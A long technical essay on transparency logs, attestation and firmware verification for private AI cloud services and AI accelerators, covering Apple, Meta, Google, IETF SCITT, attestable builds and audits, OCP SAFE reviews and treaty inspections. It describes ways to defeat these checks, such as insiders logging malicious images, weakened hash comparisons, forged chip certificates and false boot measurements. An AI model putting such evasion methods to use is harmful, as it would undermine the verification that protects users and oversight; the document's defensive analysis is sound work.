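Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It first ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log with measurements of all the code that runs on these servers. Apple promises to publish each production image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out earlier. The images include the bootloader and the firmware of the server's security processor, both unencrypted. Apple also publishes source code, but only for some security-critical parts.

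The user's device encrypts each request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each server in a small group. Before including a server, the device automatically checks that the server's attested measurements match a release in the log. A server running unlogged software might still receive the encrypted request but couldn't read it.

The design also makes it hard for an attacker to steer a particular person's request to a compromised server. An outside company relays requests and hides the user's IP address from Apple, and the credentials that authorise a request don't identify the user. An attacker who compromised one server would therefore receive requests from more or less random people.

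None of this requires anyone to have examined the release. Apple could log a malicious image, and phones would accept it at once, although outsiders might not get the file for 90 days. Apple also designs the server chip, writes the server software, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks it, so a customer who distrusted Apple would have to examine the phone's software as well as the server's. Apple's launch description doesn't mention outside witnesses.

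In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's compiled programs and confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol. They could not rebuild the programs, because Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, and the compiled files lack the labels that would make them easier to read.

The researchers also found that the live servers behaved differently from the published source. In the source, a server checks the signature on a token showing that the user's device may use the service. When they overwrote the signature with zeros, a live server still processed the request. An attacker would still need a second, valid token, so this did not open the service to everyone. But anyone who had only read the source would have believed the check was active. A reproducible build might not have revealed this either, because a setting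 could have switched the check off.

Apple pays outsiders to look for flaws in Private Cloud Compute. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), one researcher received $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The case shows that logged software can have serious flaws and that a bounty can attract the people needed to inspect it.

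### Logs that lead back to source code

Google's ArmoredWitness, the small device that countersigns other logs, has its own firmware log. The device uses USB Armory hardware, and its log entries likewise tie each binary to a source commit and toolchain. A monitor can rebuild every release and automatically raise an alarm if the hashes differ.

The ArmoredWitness bootloader also checks for proof of logging before it starts the operating system, so a thief with only the firmware signing key can't install an unlogged version. The device would still start a logged binary that didn't match its source if nobody repeated the build.

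Google applies a similar method to confidential federated computations, which it uses to collect statistics from phones. A phone encrypts its data and specifies which programs may process it. Those programs run in trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that can attest to the code they run. Google publishes source code that others can rebuild and records the approved binaries in Rekor, a public log run by the open-source project Sigstore. The phone checks for proof of the log entry before it releases its data.

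Google records its approvals in Rekor, a log it doesn't operate, although it helped found Sigstore. But Rekor also contains entries from a huge number of unrelated projects, so a monitor has to pick out the ones that concern Google's service, whereas every entry in the ArmoredWitness log concerns the same device.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp's Private Processing offers AI features such as message summaries and is meant to keep the messages hidden from Meta. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and a separate company, Cloudflare, runs its log. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), Meta adds a release to the log by archiving the file and sending its hash to Cloudflare, which returns a signature. The WhatsApp app connects to a server only if Cloudflare has signed the hash of the server's software.

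Meta also limits the use of old, flawed versions. Approval of the basic server image expires after a few weeks. Meta can withdraw a release sooner by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each signature on the list lasts only 24 hours, so an attacker can't keep using a copy of the list from before the withdrawal.

Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can get the binaries. They may have to wait about 90 days if a release contains a fix for a flaw that another company hasn't yet announced. Meta keeps the AI models and their system prompts private, but logs their hashes.

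In February 2025, six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits examined the service before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe several ways in which a log can exist without protecting anyone:

- The app didn't check which of Meta's logs a proof came from. An insider could have put a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored, and the app would have accepted it.
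- Proofs never expired, so an insider could have brought back an old image with a known flaw.
- When a server loaded a private file such as an AI model, it checked for a proof but started the service even if the check failed.

Meta fixed all three. Trail of Bits lists 28 findings in total, eight of them of high severity.

One of those eight was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the server images. Hess and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small change to the virtual machine's boot firmware. The firmware is supposed to compare all 32 bytes of the operating-system kernel's hash with the expected value, but an insider substitutes a version that compares only the first four. Matching all 32 bytes with a malicious file would be impossible in practice, but four bytes have only 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a computer can try variations of the file until one matches.

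The altered firmware behaves normally in tests. Its hash goes into the log as part of a legitimate update, and nobody notices the change. Meta has since automated its builds and added checks on each binary's origin. It says it is working towards builds that outsiders can reproduce more easily.

Cloudflare's log also lacks the consistency proofs that a Merkle tree provides. It is a series of numbered, signed entries called epochs, and no epoch contains a hash of the one before it. Suppose that one researcher downloads an epoch and another asks for it a year later. Cloudflare could give the second researcher a different entry, and the two would discover this only by comparing that particular epoch. Hess and colleagues recommended linking them:

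new log hash = *H*(old log hash, new entry)

Two readers with the same latest hash would then know they had the same history. Meta replied that an attack would already require two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would not depend on trusting one outside party. In October 2026, Meta still described the log as a simple list and not a Merkle tree.

### Whether private AI services log GPU firmware

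When Trail of Bits examined Meta's service, the servers switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked its attestation report. Hess and colleagues pointed out that an insider could connect a device that impersonated a GPU in confidential mode, recorded the data and passed the work to a real GPU. Meta fixed this by adding a check.

Meta now downloads the expected measurements from NVIDIA's RIM Service in advance. When a virtual machine starts, the host computer passes it these values. The virtual machine compares them with the GPU's signed report and shuts down if they don't match. Meta also includes in the checking code a list of allowed versions for the VBIOS and for NVSwitch, the chip that connects several GPUs. A version that NVIDIA has signed but Meta doesn't use will fail the check.

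Meta's check pins the VBIOS version number but not the hash. If NVIDIA signed a manifest with a second hash for an allowed version, the check would apparently accept it. Meta's published list of log categories includes server images, containers, AI models and the certificates of AMD processors, but has no category for NVIDIA's manifests or the VBIOS.

Firmware that comes with NVIDIA's driver may be better covered. The driver runs inside Meta's virtual machine, and Meta logs the hash of that machine's image. If the image includes the firmware files that the driver loads onto the GPU, changing one would change the logged hash, and researchers could extract the files from the image. The VBIOS is on the card, outside the image, so changing it wouldn't change the hash.

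Apple began using NVIDIA hardware in 2026. In June, it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, identify the hardware as Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. They also say that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that runs the host computers.

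Apple promises more than Meta. Apple says that its transparency guarantees cover every component, from firmware to applications, and that it will publish all binaries. It also keeps an append-only list of the hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one vendor's chip could not produce a convincing false report on its own.

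Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer of 2026. It did not explain in the announcement whether it logs NVIDIA's firmware hashes itself or accepts the values in NVIDIA's manifests, but it promised more detail in a later update to its security guide. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the guide's table of contents after a July revision. It listed chapters on release transparency and the log protocol, but none on Google Cloud or NVIDIA.

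Google's Private AI Compute avoids NVIDIA's firmware by running on TPUs. Google extended its security architecture to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the service runs only signed and authorised code. NCC Group reviewed the cryptography of the service's transparency log and how the service matches binaries to it. But Google doesn't appear to have published TPU firmware hashes that an outsider could look up in that log.

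Meta pins some NVIDIA firmware versions but accepts NVIDIA's hashes for them. Apple promises firmware transparency but has not explained how it applies to the GPU, and Google relies on its own chips. None of the three appears to have published a log entry for the hash of an NVIDIA VBIOS.

### The IETF's common framework

These logs use different formats and rules, so anyone checking several of them needs separate software for each. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has designed a framework that any industry could use.

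1. An issuer, such as a chip vendor, signs a statement about a product. The statement could be a list of reference values, a list of software components or the result of an audit.
2. The issuer sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service applies its registration policy, for example a rule about who may submit statements.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which proves that it did so.
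4. The issuer distributes the statement with the receipt. A verifier can check both without contacting the service.

For an AI chip, the statement could be a CoRIM manifest. An independent laboratory could also register its own statement about the same hash. That would be harder with the Pixel log, which can hold only Google's claims about its own images.

SCITT leaves the difficult choices to whoever runs the service. A statement may contain only a hash, so a company can register firmware without giving outsiders a copy. A service could also restrict who may read the log, which might suit companies with secrets but would mean fewer parties could monitor it.

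The SCITT working group completed the architecture in 2025 and submitted it for publication as a Proposed Standard. The architecture defines the roles and the form of a receipt, but it doesn't require vendors to register anything. No maker of AI accelerators appears to log its firmware through a SCITT service.

### The five cases

For each system, the table covers the five ways of getting altered or flawed firmware accepted. The last row is for the VBIOS of the NVIDIA GPUs in Meta's servers. This VBIOS has to pass NVIDIA's check but has no log entry of its own. "Stolen key" means that an attacker has the key that signs the software but doesn't have access to the log.

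| System | General release | Targeted release | Stolen key | Old flawed version | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel phones | Entry and image are public | Detectable if the owner checks | Detectable if the owner checks | Remains in the log | Can pass the owner's quick check |
| Apple's own AI servers | Entry is public; image follows within 90 days | User's device refuses it unless Apple logs it | User's device refuses it | Apple has to withdraw it | Log doesn't help, but aiming at one user is hard |
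| ArmoredWitness | Anyone can rebuild it from source | Device refuses it unless Google logs it | Device refuses it | Needs rollback protection | Boot check helps if the bootloader is sound |
| Google's federated computations | Anyone can rebuild it from source | Phone refuses it unless Google logs it | Phone refuses it | Google has to withdraw it | Log doesn't help |
| Meta's AI servers | Entry is public; eligible researchers get the image | App refuses it unless Cloudflare signs the entry | App refuses it | Expires within weeks or sooner | Log doesn't help |
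| NVIDIA VBIOS in Meta's servers | Hash is public but not logged | Passes if NVIDIA signs a manifest for an allowed version | Fails unless the thief can also sign manifests | Fails once Meta removes the version | Not detected |

Of the features in the table, automatic refusal of unlogged software makes the largest difference. Google's phones and Apple's servers both have public logs, but an attacker targeting one Pixel owner can usually count on that owner not checking the log. Apple's system forces the attacker to create a public entry first. Someone still has to read that entry, and a witness would make it harder to show the targeted Apple user a separate log.

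In every logged system, the operator wants outsiders to trust its software and can give at least some of them the binary to examine. Except on Pixel phones, the operator also controls a program that can reject unlogged releases. AI accelerators lack this combination. NVIDIA publishes signed manifests, but it can add or remove one without leaving the proof a log would provide, and its verifier doesn't require a log entry. AMD and the Chinese manufacturers don't appear to publish accelerator reference values that anyone could log.

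A large customer could keep a transparency log of NVIDIA's manifests and certificates without NVIDIA's help, and Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta consider this. Meta already downloads the manifests, and its servers reject other files that lack proof of logging. If several cloud companies logged every manifest they accepted, they could notice a manifest that NVIDIA had given to only one of them. They would still have only the hash of the VBIOS, so they would need the file itself to find out what had changed.

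## The case for certifying secret firmware without publishing it

Vendors keep most of the firmware on AI accelerators secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it and often can't read it. A public log of hashes doesn't solve this, because a hash shows that a release exists but not what the firmware does. Vendors are unlikely to publish the source, because competitors could read it and some of the code or tools may belong to other companies.

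Some researchers and cloud companies think a vendor can earn trust without publishing its source code. The vendor would submit the code to an inspection that outsiders have reason to trust, and a certificate would link that code to the measurement the chip reports. A verifier would then know that the firmware came from inspected source and what the inspection found.

### Building the firmware in a protected machine

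Inspecting source code is no use if the firmware on the chip was built from different source. This can happen even at an honest company. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders on a build server swapped a source file during the build, so the backdoor didn't appear in the company's repository but was in the software that customers, including government agencies, installed.

*Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) proposes running the build in a trusted execution environment (TEE), like the ones Google uses for its federated computations.

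1. The build service starts a new isolated virtual machine from a public image. Anyone can calculate the measurement that the hardware should report for this image.
2. A small supervising program in the virtual machine sets up a sandbox, a compartment that separates the build from the supervisor.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, hashes them and passes the hash to the supervisor.
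4. The supervisor locks in that hash and the build begins. Build scripts can run almost any command, so the supervisor stops trusting the sandbox at this point.
5. When the build finishes, the sandbox passes the supervisor the hash of the binary.
6. The hardware signs a certificate containing the image's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash.
7. The service publishes the certificate in a transparency log and destroys the virtual machine, so nothing carries over to the next build.

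The sandbox is necessary because a TEE protects a virtual machine from its host, but not from malicious code running inside it. Without the sandbox, a build script could replace the source hash before the hardware signed it.

A build script could still download a finished malicious binary and present it as the build's output. The certificate would be valid, because the script is part of the source that the supervisor hashed. An inspector therefore has to read the build scripts as well as the firmware code. The sandbox can also record its network traffic, which would reveal the download.

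Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on eleven programs, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages that the Debian project had not managed to make reproducible. Starting the virtual machine took 42 seconds on average, and the builds took 14% longer in total. A hardened sandbox, which intercepts every request to the operating system, slowed the builds much more.

| Build time, excluding start-up | Ordinary server | TEE with standard sandbox | TEE with hardened sandbox |
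|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven programs | 82 minutes | 94 minutes | 134 minutes |
| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |

NeoVim built faster in the TEE with the standard sandbox, probably because the virtual machine kept all its files in memory. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build configuration. This overhead is small for firmware that a vendor releases every few weeks or months.

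Attestable builds also avoid a problem that makes some firmware hard to reproduce. A firmware image may contain a bootloader that the vendor signs partway through the build. Many signature methods use a new random number each time, so the signature and the image containing it differ in every build. An attestable build only has to run once, so its image doesn't need to match one from another build.

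The verifier has to trust the maker of the TEE instead of whoever runs the build server. The prototype uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, which depend on AWS's own hardware and hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines). AMD makes both TEEs and AI accelerators, so if it built its accelerator firmware in a TEE on an AMD processor, the verifier would have to trust AMD as the maker of both.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on TEEs from different companies, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all the TEEs produce the same binary, the verifier is safe as long as one of them is sound. A vendor could do this without publishing its source, but it would have to make the build reproducible first.

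The team also checked a formal model of its protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for possible attacks. Tamarin found no way to alter the source, the binary or the build image undetected, assuming that the TEE is secure and the log has enough witnesses. But the protocol isn't meant to catch a vendor whose source is malicious. The vendor in the earlier example could build e90b from source that copies encryption keys and still get a valid certificate. An outsider would see only two hashes and couldn't interpret either.

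### Auditing the same source

Imamura proposes adding a certificate from an *attestable audit*. The auditor is a program in a TEE that hashes the secret source, tests it and puts the results in a certificate that the hardware signs. The tests could include fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail, and static analysis, which searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. An AI model could also review the code, or a proof checker could confirm that it has a stated property.

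The two certificates have two entries in common.

| Entry | Build certificate | Audit certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the source code | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the build settings | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement of the finished firmware | Yes | No |
| Audit settings, in readable form | No | Yes |
| Audit results, in readable form | No | Yes |
| Hash of private supporting material, such as a proof | No | Yes |

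The vendor sends both certificates to the verifier, which also gets an attestation report from the chip. The verifier then carries out four checks.

1. It calculates the measurements of the build and audit programs from their public releases and compares them with those in the signed certificates. A match shows that nobody altered either program.
2. It confirms that the measurement in the chip's report equals the one in the build certificate.
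3. It confirms that both certificates have the same source hash.
4. It confirms that both have the same hash of the build settings.

Suppose the vendor's ordinary source has the hash 52d8 and produces firmware with the hash 7c41. The source with the key-copying code has the hash b316 and produces firmware with the hash e90b. The vendor can't use a favourable audit of 52d8 to get e90b accepted, because the build certificate for e90b contains b316. The vendor would have to submit the key-copying code to the auditor.

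An attestable audit improves on the trusted third party that Sadeghi and Stüble proposed in 2004. As Imamura points out, the third party's signature doesn't show that it inspected anything. An attestable audit shows that a known program ran the tests. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could in principle do the same without special hardware. But the resources these proofs require grow with the complexity of the computation, which makes them impractical for a large build or a long series of tests.

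Imamura's prototype runs in an Intel SGX enclave. It checks a Python script's syntax, scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, and produces a signed certificate of the result. This is far from an audit of accelerator firmware. The prototype doesn't include the attestable build or the verifier's checks, and chip firmware is usually written in other languages, so auditing it would need different tools.

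The builder would also have to calculate the measurement the chip will report, which may not be a plain hash of the firmware file. NVIDIA would have to explain its method to whoever wrote the builder, and it left a developer's question about reproducing its GPU measurements unanswered. An AI review would need a TEE with a powerful GPU, and Imamura gives NVIDIA's as examples. But a verifier that distrusts NVIDIA's firmware would want the review to run on another company's hardware.

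An audit could also check whether firmware reports false measurements, a problem that better reference values can't reveal. *BootKeeper* (2019) describes a tool that does this for the boot firmware of ordinary computers. The tool finds the code that calculates a measurement and checks that it uses a standard hash function. It then follows the result until the firmware writes it to the computer's security chip, and rejects the firmware if any instruction changes the value on the way. The tool works on compiled firmware, which Imamura's design also allows. An accelerator would need its own version of the tool, and the audit couldn't reveal a fault in the chip's circuits.

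### How a dishonest vendor could pass the audit

The design doesn't guarantee that the tests are good. A fuzzing result shows only that the program didn't fail during one set of trials. A formal proof is stronger, but it covers only the property someone chose to prove. For example, a proof that firmware never writes outside its own memory would not rule out code that copies keys within that memory.

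Imamura also acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, and suggests that verifiers specify which audits they require. That prevents the developer from choosing an easy test, but fuzzing and AI review can give different results each time, so the developer could repeat the required audit until the firmware passed.

Because the audit program and its settings are public, the vendor could also disguise its key-copying code, run the audit in private and revise the disguise until the audit missed it. Verifiers could make this harder by choosing some tests at random after the vendor has committed to a source hash, and by requiring the auditor to log every run.

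The build tools must also be trustworthy. A compiler with a backdoor like Thompson's would add malicious code to firmware whose source had passed the audit, and the two certificates would still match. Imamura therefore requires the build and audit programs to be open to public inspection, at least as binaries. This could be difficult for a chip vendor, because the licence for a specialised compiler may forbid publishing it.

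Attacks on TEE hardware can also defeat the scheme, since anyone who extracts a TEE's attestation key can forge certificates. Imamura therefore wants a neutral third party to host the build and audit, and suggests cloud companies with tightly controlled data centres. An American cloud company might be neutral between NVIDIA and a bank, but a Chinese treaty inspector would probably not consider it neutral.

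Certificates may also need replacing. If somebody finds a serious flaw in the TEE, its maker revokes the affected version, and certificates issued under that version stop passing verification. The vendor then has to repeat the build and the audit. Unless the build is reproducible, the new binary will have a different measurement, and the vendor will have to install it on every chip even though the source hasn't changed.

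### Human reviewers under confidentiality agreements

Vendors already show secret firmware to outside reviewers. Cloud companies used to commission separate reviews of the same products and keep the results private. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) describes a shared alternative, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE), which Microsoft and Google set up with the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for data-centre hardware.

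The Open Compute Project (OCP) sets out the rules in its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023). The vendor picks a reviewer from the security companies that an OCP committee has approved. The committee judges applicants mainly on sample reports, which must show that the applicant can find flaws and can justify concluding that a flaw probably doesn't exist. New reviewers serve a one-year probation. A reviewer can't be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits, and OCP can suspend it for a serious lapse, such as endorsing firmware with a built-in password.

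Reviews have three levels:

- **Scope 1** covers the architecture and source code, including the code in read-only memory. Reviewers look for ways around secure boot, secret keys left in the code and debugging features that the vendor forgot to remove.
- **Scope 2** covers the boundaries between components, including TEEs and attestation.
- **Scope 3** covers physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to make it skip a security check.

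IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) also recommends examining the circuit design of the most sensitive parts, such as the root of trust.

The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report, which normally stays confidential, and signs a machine-readable "short-form report" for the public. The short report names the vendor, device and firmware version, gives a hash of the firmware, and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. A vendor can claim SAFE endorsement for a firmware release only if it publishes this report in OCP's public repository. Every production version needs its own review.

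A verifier could therefore accept firmware only if its hash appears in both the vendor's manifest and a reviewer's SAFE report. Intel planned to demonstrate something similar at OCP's October 2023 summit, using short-form reports to support the attestation of a machine's firmware.

Under that rule, a verifier would reject e90b unless the vendor had shown it to a reviewer. A thief with both of the vendor's signing keys would still need a reviewer's signature. The rule improves on a list that one company controls, but it has several weaknesses.

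A SAFE review has no pass or fail result. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that endorsement shows only that a review took place under a common method. Reviewers can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withholds too much information, but a published report may list unsolved problems. The verifier has to read the findings and decide which ones to tolerate. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a newer set of OCP requirements that would let reviewers confirm compliance with specific rules.

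A reviewer also can't publish anything unless the vendor asks for it, and the vendor can leave out a serious flaw while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. During that time, a verifier might accept firmware that both the vendor and the reviewer know is flawed.

Later reviews focus on changes since the last endorsed release, which the vendor describes. A reviewer who relied on the vendor's list could miss a change the vendor left out. Comparing the complete old and new source would prevent this.

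Finally, the framework doesn't specify how a reviewer should confirm that the source they read produced the firmware named in the report. A vendor could show the reviewer harmless source and supply the hash of e90b. An attestable build would prevent this, because the reviewer could sign the source hash and the build certificate would link that hash to the firmware. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest something like this, with auditors adding signed statements about particular source code to the same log as the build certificates.

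It is unclear how many accelerator vendors take part in SAFE. When the programme launched, AMD was preparing a trial short-form report for its Instinct MI300X accelerator. Bryankel also mentions Intel's demonstration and a report on an SK hynix storage drive, but does not list NVIDIA as a participant. NCC Group has reviewed Caliptra, the open root of trust, but its short-form report covers only Caliptra's firmware, not the secret firmware of a chip that contains it.

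Reviewers are also subject to the laws of their own countries. NCC Group is British and IOActive is American, so China might not accept either company's word about NVIDIA's firmware. If China sent its own reviewers, NVIDIA would worry that they might take its secrets back to China.

Baker and colleagues discuss a similar conflict over inspections of AI workloads. Human inspectors can design new tests as they learn more, but every intermediate result they see may reveal something confidential. Inspectors could volunteer to be physically isolated, or AI agents could replace them and have their memory wiped afterwards by the inspecting side. Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when agents would be reliable enough, but *Mjolnir* has since described agents that search root-of-trust firmware for vulnerabilities.

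### Reference values that two states create together

In a treaty, the inspecting state may distrust both the chip's designer and any list of measurements the designer supplies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states could create the reference values themselves by emulating a compliant start-up on technology that protects each side's secrets. They mention this option in a single sentence in an appendix and don't give a detailed procedure.

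1. The inspected state loads its secret firmware and other start-up code onto a protected machine.
2. The inspecting state loads a program that imitates the chip as it starts. The other side checks that this program can't leak the code.
3. The protected machine simulates the start-up and hashes each piece of code just as the chip would.
4. It releases only the hashes, which both states sign as reference values.

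The inspecting state would know that the values came from the code the other side loaded, not from a list someone wrote by hand. Since both states sign the values, neither could add e90b later without the other knowing.

Baker and colleagues report no prototype or trial of the idea. The emulator would have to imitate an accelerator's start-up closely enough to produce the same measurements as the real chip. As on NVIDIA's GPUs, some of those measurements depend on fuses and the state of the hardware, so the chip's designer would have to explain how each one works. If the designer is the party nobody trusts, engineers would need to check its explanation against chips they had taken apart.

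Another difficulty is that the inspecting state may not trust the protected machine. Baker and colleagues note that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is secure only if that state has other reasons to trust the hardware and software underneath it. Neither China nor the United States would be satisfied with a TEE from the other's companies. The two states might instead use a small computer cluster that they guard jointly, which the paper also suggests, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

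Emulation also doesn't show that the start-up was "compliant", because it produces correct hashes for whatever code the inspected state loads, including code with a hidden backdoor. Somebody still has to inspect the code, perhaps with an automated audit on the same machine. The inspected state may not have the firmware in usable form. For example, if China operated NVIDIA chips under a treaty, NVIDIA would have to supply the firmware and possibly the keys to decrypt it.

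### Publishing the binary but not the source

A vendor could publish the finished firmware while keeping its source secret. Imamura points out that a verifier can then calculate reference values from the file without relying on the vendor's list. This needs no TEE, confidential reviewer or reproducible build.

Some accelerator firmware is already available this way. Supermicro's *GPU Firmware for SYS-821GE-TNMR2* offers a 38-megabyte package of firmware files for AMD's MI300X, along with its SHA-256 hash. The hash is for the compressed package, so customers can use it to detect a damaged download but not to check a chip's attestation report. For that, AMD would also have to explain which files the chip measures and how.

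Binaries are particularly useful for finding a targeted release. In the earlier example, e90b is identical to 7c41 apart from the key-copying code, so a researcher with both files could compare them and examine only the differences. The vendor could hide the alteration among hundreds of harmless changes, but then it would have to explain why one data centre needed such a different build.

The usual objection is that disassembled machine code is hard to read. It lacks the programmers' comments and most of their function and variable names, and a skilled person may need weeks to understand a small part. A carefully disguised backdoor could go undetected through years of occasional inspection.

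### AI decompilation and encrypted firmware

AI has weakened this objection. Hobbyists now use it to decompile commercial video games, turning the finished programs back into readable source code, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. The work suits AI agents because they can write a piece of source code, compile it, automatically compare the output with the original program and try again until the two match.

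If the same method works for firmware, outsiders could get much of the benefit of public source without the vendor's help. The rebuilt source will have different names and comments from the vendor's, but once it compiles to exactly the vendor's binary, anyone with the same compiler can repeat the build and confirm the match. Reviewers could then read the source or, without a TEE, run the kinds of audit that Imamura proposes.

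Accelerator firmware may be harder to reverse-engineer than games. Researchers might not have the vendor's compiler, without which an exact match could be impossible. The small processors inside a GPU may use unusual instructions, and their code may depend on undocumented hardware. Rebuilding a program also doesn't show why a particular instruction is there, so a reviewer could still mistake a deliberate flaw for an ordinary bug. But firmware is often much smaller than a commercial game, and an inspector may need to understand only the parts that handle keys, measurements and updates.

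Encryption can prevent this kind of inspection. A vendor can distribute firmware that only the chip can decrypt, using a key stored in its hardware. Outsiders can hash the encrypted file to confirm that two customers received the same one, but they can't use AI to decompile it. Better decompilation may encourage vendors to encrypt more, since competitors and attackers can use the same tools as inspectors.

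How much a vendor loses by leaving firmware readable depends partly on what its rivals already have. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have taken much of the valuable design information for leading AI chips, which would make further disclosure less harmful. That argument is weaker for a new chip whose designs haven't leaked.

A large customer or a treaty could require the vendor to publish a decrypted copy of each release, as Apple does with the bootloader and security-processor firmware of its own AI servers. If the chip measures the code after decrypting it, a verifier can calculate the reference value from that copy. If the chip measures the encrypted file, the vendor also has to prove that the published copy matches it. The vendor could release the decryption key for that version, or have a program in a TEE decrypt the file and certify the hashes of the encrypted and decrypted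 versions.

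## The case against relying on the chip vendor's firmware at all

Signed manifests, public source, logs and certified audits help a verifier decide which measurements to accept, but they work only if the measurement in a report describes the code the chip is running. A bank checking a cloud company's servers can reasonably assume this. The assumption is much weaker between rival states, because the chip's designer may be working for the other side.

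Suppose China inspects an American data centre full of NVIDIA chips, or the United States inspects a Chinese one full of Huawei chips. The inspectors have a perfect list of reference values. Its only entry is 7c41, the vendor's ordinary firmware, which both states have rebuilt after reading the source. The chips will still pass the check if their designer has made them run the altered build, e90b, and report 7c41.

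The designer could also be hostile to the state that operates the chips. If China runs NVIDIA chips under American inspection, the inspectors may trust the designer, but China will worry that the firmware copies its secrets. In a treaty with inspections on both sides, at least one state will therefore distrust the designer, whichever company's chips they use. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research more often assumes a dishonest manufacturer than a dishonest designer. They think the extra problems a dishonest designer creates may be solvable, but these problems affect every stage of attestation.

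### The earliest code measures everything after it

Each piece of firmware hashes the next one before starting it, but nothing on the chip checks the first piece. A designer could hide e90b by writing the first piece to record 7c41 in its place. The chip would then sign the false measurement as usual.

Baker and colleagues compare this with Thompson's compiler, which hid its own backdoor. They expect attestation to catch less sophisticated alterations, but not necessarily this one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly expect remote attestation to give robust results only if the secret key in the hardware is sound. They argue that inspectors usually have to verify a computer system from the hardware upwards.

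### Nobody can replace read-only code

The first code to run is usually in read-only memory. This protects customers because the vendor can't change that code once the chip has left the factory, even if a government orders it to. But a backdoor that was there from the start will remain for the chip's whole life, and it might look like an ordinary mistake. Baker and colleagues give the example of flaws in the read-only boot code of Apple devices, which no software update could fix.

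A state that found such a flaw in its rival's accelerators could refuse to rely on them or demand new ones. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Another proposal is to revoke the vendor's signing key and give the inspecting state the authority to approve firmware. The vendor could then no longer sign e90b for those chips. However, the vendor also wrote the code that enforces the revocation, and could have left itself a way to bypass it.

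### The designer vouches for the chip's identity

Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the vendor's certificate, a verifier would know only that some key had signed the report. She wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

A dishonest vendor could use its certificates to invent a chip.

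1. The vendor generates a key pair on an ordinary computer.
2. It signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine accelerator.
3. When the verifier sends a nonce, software on the computer puts it in a report with the measurement 7c41 and signs the report.

The verifier's checks all pass, although no accelerator took part. The data centre could submit such reports for a machine whose real accelerator was running e90b. The vendor could do the same by keeping copies of the keys it puts into real chips.

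Harack and colleagues describe some partial defences. Both states could monitor the supply chain, and inspectors could watch engineers install the chips. Each chip would then have to answer a cryptographic request every few seconds, which would give its operator little time to tamper with it. These requests work only if nobody has copied the chips' keys. Inspectors could also use adhesive glitter to identify chips, by photographing the pattern and comparing it on later visits. A matching pattern would show that the chip was the same one as before, but not that it had signed the reports.

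The state that hosts the chips may not need the designer's help, because recent physical attacks have extracted attestation keys from trusted execution environments (TEEs). Intel maintained in its notice about one such attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position and said it had no plans to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, said that their attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on a TEE in the main processor. In July 2026, slides by Sardar (2026) still listed no CVE number (the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability) for that attack.

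Commercial customers may accept the companies' position because the cloud provider guards the building and has no wish to attack its own machines. But under a treaty, the state with physical access to the chips also has a reason to cheat.

### Inspectors would have to destroy the chips

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts if they could see exactly what was in each chip. Harack and colleagues know of no way to do this without destroying the chip, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Inspectors can photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, then remove it to photograph the next. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no problems in one chip doesn't rule out problems in the others.

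Inspectors could destroy a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain a backdoor, and the inspectors examine *k* of them perfectly, then

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

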